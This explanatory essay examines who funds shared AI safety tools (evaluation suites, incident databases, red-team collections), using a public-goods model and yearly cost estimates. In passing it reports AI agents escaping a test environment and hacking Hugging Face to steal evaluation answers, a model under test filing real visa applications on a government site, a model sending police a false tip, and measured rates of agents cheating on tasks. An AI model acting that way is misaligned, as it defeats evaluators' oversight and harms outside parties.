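# Who Pays for Shared AI Safety Infrastructure

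## What shared safety infrastructure is and why labs pay too little for it

Shared safety infrastructure is the tools and data that many AI labs use to find or prevent AI harms, but that no single lab has to maintain. The labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They test their models in private, but they also use shared material, including published tests, records of past failures, and attacks that broke earlier models. Government institutes, universities and insurers can use this material too. Maintaining it costs money every year, and each user is better off if another pays.

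There is clearly demand for such tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists secure evaluation infrastructure and shared incident reporting among the needs that recur across all its research areas, and warns that investment in AI capabilities still outpaces safety work. Some writers use the term "AI safety infrastructure" more broadly. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) applies it to any system or process outside an AI model that helps safety research, including computing clusters. A second user can copy tools and data at almost no cost, but not clusters, and this difference matters for funding.

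### Three kinds of infrastructure

An evaluation suite is a maintained set of tests that measure what an AI model can or will do, along with the software to run and score them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, launched one such suite, Inspect Evals, in November 2024 with Canada's Vector Institute and the nonprofit Arcadia Impact. Allaire's *Announcing Inspect Evals* lists tests of coding, mathematics, cybersecurity and safeguards, among other fields. By September 2025 the suite held more than 90 evaluations. Arcadia Impact listed the UK institute, its American counterpart CAISI (the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), the research organisation RAND, and METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, among the suite's users. Without the suite, testers would have to start from the research code behind each test, which is often no longer maintained.

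An incident database is a curated public record of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. Sean McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, and it now holds more than 5,000 reports. The examples it gives of incidents are a self-driving car that kills a pedestrian and a facial recognition system that leads police to arrest an innocent person. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) lists central banks, intergovernmental organisations, companies and educators among those who rely on the database, and reports over 400,000 active users in 2025.

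A red-team collection is a stored set of attacks and prompts that have made AI models misbehave, which developers use to test and repair other models. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute, the security company Gray Swan and several frontier labs to analyse the attacks from a large public competition, in which human red-teamers attacked real models and their defences to find weaknesses. One such exercise, which the UK institute ran with Gray Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own).

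Users outside the labs want these tools for their own reasons. Government testers need evaluations that a model's developer did not write. Insurers need records of losses. EconoFact reports that they struggled to cover cyberattacks because they lacked reliable historical data, and compares that situation with AI. Journalists and standards bodies use the incident database too. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that The Guardian used the database's analysis in a story on deepfake fraud, and that the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, based its framework for reporting AI incidents partly on the same work.

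### Public goods, club goods and free-riding

A public good, such as national defence, is something that one party can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to withhold from those who don't pay. The economist Paul Samuelson described the first property in 1954, writing of a good of which each person's consumption "leads to no subtractions from any other individual's consumption". Richard Musgrave added the second five years later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* entry.

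A club good, such as a cinema showing, is something that members can share without using it up and can stop non-members from using. James Buchanan introduced the idea in 1965 to close what he called "the awesome Samuelson gap" between purely private and purely public goods.

Some shared safety infrastructure is a public good, and some is a club good. Anyone can copy the code of Inspect Evals, so it is a public good. A red-team collection that a few labs and government institutes keep among themselves is a club good, and they have a reason not to publish it, since attackers could use it too. The owner of a tool can move it from one category to the other. The AI Incident Database is free to read, but McGregor has offered sponsors early and guaranteed access to its data, which moves it towards being a club good.

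Maintenance is scarce even when a tool's code is free, because an engineer who spends a day on one user's urgent bug cannot spend that day on another's.

Free-riding means using a shared good while leaving others to pay for it. When members of a group share an interest, anyone who advances it benefits all of them, including those who paid nothing, so the shared interest gives no single member a reason to pay. Mancur Olson made this argument in 1965 and restated it in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics (Olson 2008). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example. Bob and Sally each value a radio station at 100, and it costs 150. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If Bob pays alone, he loses 50 and Sally gains 100, and the reverse holds if Sally pays alone. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does, so they get no station.

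Olson saw two ways for a group to get its members to pay for a shared good. The group can be small enough for its members to bargain, or it can use "selective incentives", which are rewards and penalties that depend on whether a member paid. Medical associations, for example, give members access to journals, referrals and insurance.

### A model with four labs

Frontier AI has few labs, and they differ greatly in size. A model with four of them shows what that does to the result. Call them A, B, C and D. Each year lab i pays g_i towards common tools, in millions of dollars, and G is the sum of all payments. Its net gain is

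b_i ln(G) − g_i

where b_i stands for how much the lab values the tools: 10 for A, 6 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. The natural logarithm, ln, builds in diminishing returns. Every doubling of G adds the same amount, so the second million does far more good than the twentieth.

An extra dollar from lab i raises its own gain by b_i/G dollars, the derivative of b_i ln(G). Paying makes sense for the lab as long as b_i/G is greater than 1, which means until G reaches b_i. Lab A therefore wants total spending to reach $10 million, B wants $6 million, C $3 million and D $1 million.

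A gains by adding to the total as long as it is below $10 million, and stops there. Another dollar would then return only 60 cents to B, 30 cents to C and 10 cents to D, so none of them pays anything. Voluntary giving therefore stops at G = 10, with A paying all of it. No other outcome is stable, because at that level B, C and D would each withdraw any payment they had been making.

For the labs as a group, an extra dollar is worth (10 + 6 + 3 + 1)/G, or 20/G, so spending should continue until G = 20. The second $10 million would be worth $6.9 million to A, $4.2 million to B, $2.1 million to C and $0.7 million to D. No lab would buy it alone, because each would gain less than the $10 million cost, even though the four together would gain $13.9 million.

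Regulators, insurers, researchers and the public benefit as well. If their combined weight is 20, the best total for everyone rises to 40.

| Whose benefit counts | Value of an extra dollar | Spending stops at |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A alone | 10/G | $10 million |
| All four labs | 20/G | $20 million |
| The labs and the public | 40/G | $40 million |

The gap between the last two rows matters for anyone designing a fund. Going from $20 million to $40 million costs $20 million and brings the labs only $13.9 million. Even labs that cooperated perfectly would refuse to pay for that step by themselves. (How they might divide a $20 million bill is a separate question, since the formula fixes the total and leaves the shares open.)

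Olson called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". The member with the highest demand buys the amount it wants, and the others receive that amount automatically, so they have no reason to add to it. Lab A gets half of the labs' combined benefit but pays the whole cost. Olson saw the same imbalance in military alliances and international organisations. Inequality raises total funding, though. Four equal labs with a weight of 5 each would have the same joint optimum of $20 million, but their voluntary contributions would total only $5 million.

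In the model, an unconditional gift from an outside donor replaces the largest lab's money dollar for dollar until the gift passes $10 million. If a charity gives $4 million, lab A needs to add only $6 million to reach the level it wants, and the total stays at $10 million. Real payers are unlikely to adjust so exactly. Olson notes that the results become less extreme once one allows for income effects, because a member who has paid less has more left to spend on the good. But a donor still has good reason to make a gift conditional on what the labs pay.

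### What the model leaves out

The weights are invented, so the order of the three totals is more reliable than the differences between them. The formula also omits several motives, which would not all change the totals in the same direction.

Bargaining raises contributions. The model assumes each lab decides alone, whereas Olson expected small groups to reach voluntary agreements if they had enough time. Such an agreement could move four labs from $10 million towards $20 million. It gives them no reason to go further, because the public takes no part in the bargaining.

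Concern for reputation also leads labs to spend more, though perhaps not where the money is most needed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran internal tests on the other's public models, and *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) records that one aim was to demonstrate that labs can work together on safety. Companies get credit for a joint exercise that carries their names, but very little for fixing bugs in a common test suite. In the same year Arcadia Impact had to appeal for $50,000 to keep Inspect Evals adequately staffed, and individual grantmakers supplied it. One of them, Marius Hobbhahn, wrote that a large funder should be giving the project hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

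Rivalry mostly reduces what labs give, because a tool that helps everyone also helps competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models labs that race for a commercial prize while a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin all. In that model, the contest for the prize accounts for 44 to 65 percent of the extra catastrophe risk that racing creates, depending on how dangerous full-speed development is. The model examines research speed and holds safety effort fixed, so these figures do not measure willingness to pay for tools, but the same motive readily applies to that spending. Suppose lab A counts every dollar its rivals gain as a loss of 20 cents. An extra dollar of spending is then worth (10 − 0.2 × 10)/G to A, and A stops at $8 million. The shared danger gives A a reason to spend more, since A is safer when its rivals' models are safer, but A's weight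 of 10 already includes that benefit.

The prospect of government action can make a lab more or less willing to fund shared safety tools. A lab may fund common tests to show that no law is necessary, or to prepare for one. In September 2026 the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, joined a voluntary agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. As Gan notes, the accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no penalties. Audits require tests, so the accord probably makes a good evaluation suite more valuable to the companies that signed. But a lab that expects the government to start paying for the tools has a reason to wait.

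Another reason to pay is to shape the tests. A funder with a say in what a test suite measures gets something that free-riders do not, which makes influence what Olson called a selective incentive. The AI Incident Database offers its sponsors "direct input into the development of the database". Such offers raise more money but may make the tool less useful to non-payers.

Start-up costs make the underfunding worse. Under the logarithm, even a small sum buys something useful, but a new tool may need a large outlay before it yields anything. If no lab values the tool enough to cover that outlay alone, the labs are back in the position of Bob and Sally. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) suggests that fixed costs and spillovers to other firms already leave exploratory safety research undersupplied. Its unusual remedy is compulsory insurance through a body that the insurers or the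 AI firms own jointly, which would in effect make the owners fund such research together.

On balance, the forces that push spending up could plausibly raise it above what the largest lab would choose alone. Of these forces, only the threat of regulation makes labs consider the benefit to the public.

### AI safety as a global public good

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to countries in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They argue that markets may undersupply AI safety because a company bears the cost of its safety measures but cannot capture most of the benefit. States are also tempted to let others pay. The researchers think that treating AI safety as a global public good gives governments a case for investing public money and coordinating with one another, and that climate and health policy offer models. They also borrow Olson's idea of a "privileged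 group", whose members gain enough from a good to supply it whatever others do. A great power might fund safety work for this reason, much as lab A funds the first $10 million.

The authors acknowledge that the label doesn't always fit. Low risk from AI may benefit everyone, but achieving it often takes ordinary scarce goods such as computing power, research money and skilled people. States can also keep tools to themselves for strategic advantage. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* adds that building shared infrastructure with an adversary could reveal sensitive details of a country's own systems, and that the gain may be small where much infrastructure already exists.

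Safety work can also advance capabilities. Blomquist and colleagues think that testing protocols, monitoring tools and incident response procedures can be separated from capability research, but that evaluation frameworks requiring sophisticated AI reasoning cannot. Rivals can therefore share a simple test suite more easily than an advanced one.

Treating AI safety as everyone's responsibility raises political objections about who should pay. It can weaken the claim that the leading developers and states should act first. Companies may invest less in safety advances if they expect to have to give them away. Poorer countries, which had little part in building frontier AI, may think common safety requirements would slow their own development.

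Blomquist and colleagues also distinguish global goods by how individual efforts combine. Some depend on the sum of everyone's contributions, and the four-lab formula describes those. Others need a single breakthrough that everyone can then adopt, such as a new method for proving that software behaves as intended. For these, it makes sense to concentrate money on the strongest team. A third group, which includes disease control, depends on the weakest participant. The formula fails for this group because $10 million from the largest lab buys little protection against an accident at a developer that runs no tests.

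## What evaluation suites and red-team collections cost to keep useful

The four-lab model treats spending on shared tools as one yearly sum. For an evaluation suite, that sum pays people to write tasks, check them and attempt them. It also covers running each new model on the tasks, maintaining the software, keeping the answers secret and replacing tasks that are no longer informative, which will be necessary for as long as models improve. Maintainers have published prices for some of these items. The other costs have to be estimated, and a funder should ask to see the assumptions behind the estimates.

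### The cost lines of an evaluation suite

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives a public price for writing tasks. According to Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, the organisers offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500, or $500,000 in all. They received over 70,000 submissions, of which about 13,000 defeated several leading models and went on to human review, and 2,500 reached the final set. The 550 prizes averaged $909, but prize spending was only $200 per final question because most successful contributors got only an offer of co-authorship. The $200 figure therefore understates the cost for a less prestigious suite, whose organisers will have to pay for most of its tasks.

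Expert checking is easy to skimp on. The reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes per question, and the research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29 percent of the chemistry and biology questions had incorrect or misleading answers (The Decoder, *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*). *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repaired the faulty items, and models then scored 7 to 10 points higher.

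Even carefully vetted evaluation suites can still contain many errors. FrontierMath is a set of mostly unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted for the research organisation Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42 percent of the set, according to the changelog in its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

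A human baseline is the score that skilled people get on the same tasks. Without one, a reader can't tell whether a model that scores 60 percent is better or worse than a professional. The cost is the number of tasks, the number of people, the hours each task takes and the hourly rate, all multiplied together. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. If three people each spent eight hours on each of 100 such problems, at an assumed $100 an hour, the baseline would cost $240,000. Maintainers can save money by testing people on a sample of the tasks.

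Some tests also need experts to grade the answers. First Proof (2026), a project that gives AI systems new research problems in mathematics, brought 30 expert reviewers together for two days in October 2026 to grade five systems on ten problems. Running all ten problems cost $36 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and $1,888 for ProofCouncil, a more elaborate system built on the same model. At an assumed $1,000 a day each, the reviewers' time would be worth $60,000.

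Automatic checking shifts the cost of grading from experts to computing. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* tests whether models can settle 68 open mathematical problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. No expert has to grade the results, but the budget for each model is up to $300 per problem, or $20,400 in total.

The computing bill depends heavily on which models testers run and at what effort setting. The testing company Artificial Analysis (2026) compared the ten highest-scoring models on its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests, and found costs from $0.96 to $13.04 per task. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at its lowest effort setting, for $0.98 per task, and 58 at its highest, for $10.04. Cheaper runs are risky in safety tests because they may miss a dangerous ability that a determined user would pay to bring out.

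Software upkeep means maintaining the harness, the program that gives tasks to a model and scores its answers. In January 2026 Epoch AI had to upgrade its copy of Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software. Corrections also take work. According to the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, Epoch fixed one faulty problem statement, reran that problem on every model that had scored over 10 percent, and adjusted the published scores.

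Secure hosting keeps the answers away from developers and models. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. The Ukrainian news report *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026) describes the episode. Maintainers of private tests now have to plan for the possibility that the system being tested will try to steal the answers.

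### How tests wear out

A test is saturated when the leading models score so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate them. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, its hardest section, became saturated within 14 months of its launch in July 2025, when the best model scored about 5 percent. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a later score of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra solved 40 of the 41 private problems, or 97.6 percent. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) that AI had by then solved every problem in the tier at least once and that Epoch had declared it saturated.

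Some of the rise may come from the corrections of June 2026, when Epoch repaired 12 Tier 4 problems and discarded 7, since a model can't score on a problem whose official answer is wrong. The corrections had little lasting value for anyone who wanted to rank the best models, because the section stayed useful for only another three months.

The meaning of saturation depends on what a safety test measures. A test of dangerous abilities is most useful while models fail it, because failure is evidence that a model can't do the harmful thing. Once models pass, a tester needs a harder test to learn how far the ability goes. A test of safeguards becomes less informative when every attack in it fails, because the model may be robust or its developer may have fixed only its weaknesses to those particular attacks.

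Leakage means test questions or answers get into a model's training data, so a high score may reflect memory. A model with web access can also look answers up. Humanity's Last Exam searched for questions that models could answer only with a search tool, checked each by hand and removed those that were easy to find online. It also keeps a private set of questions to measure whether models have adapted to the public one.

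It is hard to tell how much leakage inflates a given score. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test of the ability to exploit software flaws, but 39 percent on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to *GPT-6 Astra* by the software company noze. The new version may be harder, so memory may not explain the whole drop. Epoch made a cleaner comparison using FrontierMath, which OpenAI funded. OpenAI can see 28 of the original 48 private Tier 4 problems. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of those and 55 percent of the 20 that OpenAI cannot see. Epoch found no statistically significant difference, and leakage would have produced a gap in the opposite direction.

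Humanity's Last Exam needed a reissue less than two years after its release. Scale AI reported that leading models answered fewer than 10 percent of the questions correctly at launch. Its makers have since produced HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge. When Artificial Analysis adopted it in October 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 already scored 68 percent overall and 78 percent on the reasoning half. The makers also maintain HLE-Rolling, which they update continually. They have replaced some of its easy questions with harder unpublished ones, which was possible only because they had collected more good questions than they released.

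Replacement tests can include questions that models already solve reliably. At launch, seven leading models solved 30 of the 70 research-level physics questions in CritPt v2 in all five attempts, and Artificial Analysis uses only the other 40. Its index has also changed quickly. Version 4 appeared in January 2026, and in September Artificial Analysis dropped GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, as saturated. Version 5 followed in October, with 60 percent of its weight on tests that keep their questions or answers private.

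Stricter scoring can extend a test's life. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 544 prompts that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try, which would normally count as saturation. When models had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86 percent. The maintainer pays for the extra computing, since each question needs several runs. New tasks still cost money. Google DeepMind launched the exam with a three-week public contest that offered $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still fail (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

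### A sample yearly budget

This example estimates the cost of maintaining a private suite of 300 tasks for AI agents, half of which are replaced each year. Three inputs have a published basis. The writing fee of $2,000 lies between the two prizes for Humanity's Last Exam. The number of candidates reviewed for each task kept, about five, also comes from that exam. The computing price is the $6.24 per task that Artificial Analysis measured for GPT-6 Astra, applied here to each attempt. Everything else is an assumption, including wages, hours, the number of models, software and hosting.

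| Cost line | Basis | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing tasks | $2,000 per accepted task | $600,000 | $300,000 |
| Expert checking | 8.5 hours per accepted task at $100 an hour, including rejected candidates | $255,000 | $127,500 |
| Human baselines | Three people for four hours each, on a third of the new tasks, at $100 an hour | $120,000 | $60,000 |
| Computing | 30 new models, three attempts per task; in later years, also ten older models on the new tasks | $168,480 | $196,560 |
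| Software upkeep | Two engineers at $200,000 each | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Secure hosting | Isolated machines, access records and a yearly security test | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | | $1,643,480 | $1,184,060 |

Replacement has no separate row because its cost is included in the first four. In a later year it accounts for about $516,000, including the cost of running older models on the new tasks so that their scores stay comparable. The yearly total would fall to about $0.93 million if tasks lasted four years and rise to $1.70 million if they lasted only one, which is close to what happened with Tier 4. Depending on the models chosen, computing in a later year would cost from about $30,000, at the lowest price Artificial Analysis found, to about $411,000, at the highest.

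A one-off grant of $1.6 million therefore pays for only the first year of this suite. After that year, half the tasks are no longer informative, and the maintainers have no money to replace them or to test the next model.

Cutting the suite from 300 tasks to 100 would extend the same grant to only two years, because the engineers and secure machines cost $500,000 a year regardless of the number of tasks. These fixed costs are a good reason to have one team maintain many tests, as Inspect Evals does. The $50,000 that Arcadia Impact sought for that project would pay one engineer for three months at the salary assumed here.

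### Why red-team collections are closer to club goods

A red-team collection becomes less useful in much the same way, and its owner must also decide who may see it. Publishing everything would let small developers test their models and let researchers check safety claims, but it would also give attackers working methods. An attack that one company has blocked may still succeed against another company's model, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour). Publication also shortens the collection's useful life, because developers can train models to refuse its exact prompts without fixing the underlying weakness.

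When a collection is secret, outside researchers can't confirm that an attack works, study why it works across several models, or notice that the collection omits an important kind of misuse. Such a collection is a club good, but its membership has to stay limited because each new member might leak the attacks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-funded nonprofit, runs one such club. Its six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's written testimony for a congressional hearing in June 2026 (Meserole 2026). In March 2025 the members signed an agreement to exchange information about flaws in models, attempts to break into or manipulate models, and model abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons (Frontier Model Forum, *FMF Information Sharing*). The flaws include jailbreaks, which are prompts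 that get a model past its safeguards.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had shared collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to improve their safeguards. The Forum's *Progress Update* describes a confidential exchange with legal protection for intellectual property and rules to satisfy competition law. The Forum has also used the exchange to build evaluation datasets for biological and cyber risks. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other frontier developers, and to open further channels to governments and others as needed.

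These terms allow members to free-ride. The agreement is voluntary and permits sharing but sets no minimum. The progress report doesn't count the attacks exchanged or break down contributions by company, so an outsider can't tell whether all six members contribute or whether one or two supply the others.

The security company Gray Swan keeps its attacks private but publishes the scores in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which it launched on 1 December 2026. The tracker covers 17 tests and has reports on 78 models, and anyone may reuse its charts and data with credit. Most public data on model safety come from developers' own tests, so the tracker gives outsiders something to compare them with. In its test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, the rates ranged from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Customers can act on these figures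 without seeing the test items, but researchers who doubt them have to rely on Gray Swan's description of its methods.

Maintainers of evaluation suites face a milder form of the same choice, and their terms vary widely.

| Suite or collection | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | All 2,500 questions in the main set; a further set is private |
| Humanity's First Exam | About a fifth of the prompts |
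| FrontierMath | 12 of 338 problems |
| Gray Swan's tracker | Scores and methods; test items are private |
| Frontier Model Forum's exchange | General guidance and progress reports; attacks stay with members |

Gray Swan replaces old attacks through public competitions, which give a rough idea of the cost. It has held 19 since September 2024 and paid out more than $1 million in prizes, about $450,000 a year. In the November 2026 competition, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to the models and broke their safeguards 157,308 times. Someone also has to pay for the computing behind those messages and for judging the results. Checking only one success in a hundred, at five minutes each, would take staff about 130 hours.

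Club members already have a reason to pay for attacks they can use on their own models, but much less reason to pay for access by university researchers or small developers. A charity or government with limited money may therefore achieve more by funding that access than by adding to the collection. For example, it could fund a secure facility where approved researchers can run the attacks without copying them.

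### Signs of neglect

A funder can detect decline before users start to leave. The simplest measure of stale tasks is the share that every leading model solves on every attempt, which was 43 percent for CritPt v2 at launch. Another warning sign is several leading models stuck at nearly the same score, well below 100 percent. The scoring key may contain wrong answers, and an expert can check by reading the questions that all of those models miss.

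Broken harnesses are easy to find by having an engineer who has never used the suite install it from the public instructions and try to reproduce one published score. If that takes days, other users have probably given up. Frequent small corrections in the changelog are a good sign, because every large set of questions contains errors. A long gap between corrections usually means that nobody is looking for errors.

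A backlog of unreviewed submissions is the most direct sign of a staff shortage. Outsiders send in new tasks, corrections and error reports for free, but someone with the relevant knowledge has to judge each one. Humanity's Last Exam ended its paid error-reporting scheme in March 2025, and Zhai and colleagues were still repairing its questions in 2026. A grant agreement can require maintainers to publish the number of submissions waiting and the age of the oldest. These figures cost almost nothing to publish and are hard to disguise.

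## What incident databases cost and why labs hold back their data

An incident database also needs people to review submissions. Software can collect news stories, but a person has to decide whether an AI system contributed to the harm, whether the incident is already recorded, and how to describe allegations that haven't been tested in court. The AI Incident Database does this on a small budget, using public sources. Labs know far more about their own failures, but their lawyers have reasons to keep that information private.

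### One report's path through the database

To submit a local news story about a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance to the AI Incident Database, a reader fills in a form with the story's web address, title, author, dates and full text. According to Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, an editor then searches the existing records, because all the stories about one event belong to a single incident. The editor also checks that the story describes a specific event, that the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system, and that the harm goes beyond ordinary inconvenience. A chatbot outage usually fails the last test, even if thousands of people complain.

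If the event is new, the editor writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, separating allegations from established facts. The record also lists who built the system, who used it, who was harmed and which products were involved. One editor said in an interview on the AI Incident Database site that finding the first date of harm and the system's developer can take a long time, and that complete submissions reduce the work.

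Labelling makes incidents comparable. According to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, classify each incident independently. Colleagues review the labels, and a random selection gets a further check before publication. Editors keep updating the record afterwards, for example by adding a regulator's notice to the same incident if the regulator later investigates the robotaxi.

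The guide gives no costs, so the estimate below combines published report counts with assumed hours and wages. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) counted more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents, or about four reports per incident. The total passed 5,000 reports by January 2026, which implies roughly 1,500 new reports a year. The estimate uses $50 an hour for editors and annotators.

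| Step | Assumed effort | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Researching and writing new incident records | 375 incidents, two hours each | $37,500 |
| Adding further reports to those records | 1,125 reports, half an hour each | $28,125 |
| Labelling | Two annotators for an hour each, plus a half-hour review, for 375 incidents | $46,875 |
| Code upkeep | Half of one engineer's time, at $200,000 a year | $100,000 |
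| Total before hosting | | $212,500 |

The total is less than a fifth of the yearly cost of the 300-task test suite in the previous section, or about 53 cents for each of the database's 400,000 users. It excludes rejected submissions, management and new projects. If editing and labelling took twice as long, the total would rise to $325,000.

Hosting cost little until December 2025, when traffic exceeded the free capacity of the database's servers. McGregor reported that in November alone, users had transferred enough data to download the complete database nearly 80,000 times, and he suspected that some of them were AI agents. A single copy costs almost nothing to supply, so the maintainers could still let everyone read the records for free while charging heavy automated users for a fast connection.

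### Who has paid so far

Partners have donated some of the most expensive work. CSET supplied annotators, and the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the nonprofit UL Research Institutes, announced in *DSRI Partners With Responsible AI Collaborative to Research AI Incidents* that it was taking on development of the code. Labelling and code make up $146,875 of the $212,500 in the estimate above. If both partners left, the database would need a six-figure sum to pay for work that had never been in its budget.

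Public accounts don't show how large that bill would be. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a profile of the nonprofit that runs the database, shows no revenue, expenses or employees for 2023. The tax-filing text in Granted AI's *Responsible AI Collaborative* attributes this to the nonprofit's fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, which reports all the expenses. A fiscal sponsor is an established charity that handles money for a smaller project. A prospective donor should therefore ask for the sponsor's accounts of the project and a list of donated staff time.

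In 2023 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended a $100,000 grant for maintaining the database, which would cover less than half of the estimated cost for one year. But McGregor doubts that philanthropy is a good way to fund maintenance. In his January 2026 appeal, he hoped foundations would help extend the database's impact, but he looked to companies for long-term funding. He invited anyone who thought he was wrong about foundations to contact him.

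Some donors will fund upkeep. Open Philanthropy's grant was explicitly for maintenance, and individual grantmakers paid to keep Inspect Evals staffed. But these were small sums, and a maintainer can't hire a permanent editor on a single grant. McGregor's alternative, a sponsorship scheme, has the same weakness because it began as a one-year trial. The length of the commitment probably matters more than whether the payer is a charity or a company. A foundation that promised $200,000 a year for five years would offer more security than a sponsor that reconsidered every year.

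McGregor is seeking sponsors among governance, risk and compliance firms, which sell software and advice for managing risks and following rules. AI incidents create demand for their services. Some companies already profit from the database's audience without paying for the database. McGregor found that a Google search for its web address returned a full page of ads from companies that had bought the search term. Trustible (2026), an AI governance software company, leads the first sponsors' group. It plans to build the incident data into its own product and collaborate on research.

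Giving any sponsor early access and a say in development could cause problems. A compliance firm might see a report about one of its clients before the public does, giving the client time to lobby the editors. Sponsors could also push for more detail on the risks their software covers and less on harms to people who will never buy it. Editors make many judgement calls that a sponsor might want to influence, such as whether a harm is serious enough to include. It would be safer to sell reliable connections and technical support, and to let sponsors comment on data formats but not on individual incidents. The published guide also helps, because outsiders can check the editors' decisions against its rules.

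### What labs could give besides money

Labs can also contribute data. The database relies on news stories, court filings and other public documents, and Atherton and McGregor warn that it probably underrepresents harms inside private organisations. Its rules also exclude most errors that never leave testing. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot just in time counts as a near miss, but a robot detecting its own fault and shutting down usually doesn't. Labs would learn a lot from one another's records of safeguards that only just worked.

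Complete reports from labs would save little money on editing. If each saved an editor two hours, 50 reports a year would save about $5,000. Lab reports are valuable because they contain facts that no editor could find. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes an example that Anthropic disclosed in October 2026. A model under test was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice page failed to load, the model found the real State Department site and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there across May and August. The State Department could see the applications, but Anthropic's records were needed to explain how a test had produced them.

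A fund that accepted data in place of dues would have to specify what each report must contain and how soon it must arrive. If it only counted reports, a lab could meet its quota by reporting trivial faults.

### How a record of harm becomes evidence

McGregor expected companies and governments to build their own incident databases and share the contents. In June 2026, eight years after he started, he wrote that this had not happened as he hoped, and blamed liability for much of the companies' reluctance. A plaintiff seeking compensation has to prove harm, and a good incident report describes the harm, its cause and often what the company knew at the time. The plaintiff may obtain that report during discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side can demand the other's documents, so the companies that best understand AI failures have a strong reason not to write them down.

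McGregor thinks the danger is growing because courts have begun to treat software as a product that can be defective. In March 2026, a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, while about 2,000 similar lawsuits awaited the outcome. OpenAI faces a growing number of product liability suits.

A second case in Hoefer's article shows how candour can hurt a company. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected it in late September and in early October told the police, who criticised the delay of roughly two months. Investigators need an honest timeline to prevent a repeat, but a plaintiff can use the same timeline to identify dates when the company could have acted sooner.

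Anthropic disclosed both cases, so liability doesn't stop all disclosure. But in each case a public body had received something from the model and might have traced it to its source. Labs have less reason to reveal failures that no outsider could detect, and these two disclosures are weak evidence of how many such failures occur.

McGregor advises companies to record incidents internally and have their lawyers turn the lessons into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. He is working with Arcadia Impact on ways to do this. The approach could make each company's products safer, but other labs would still have to discover the same faults themselves.

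### Security first, or protection for those who report

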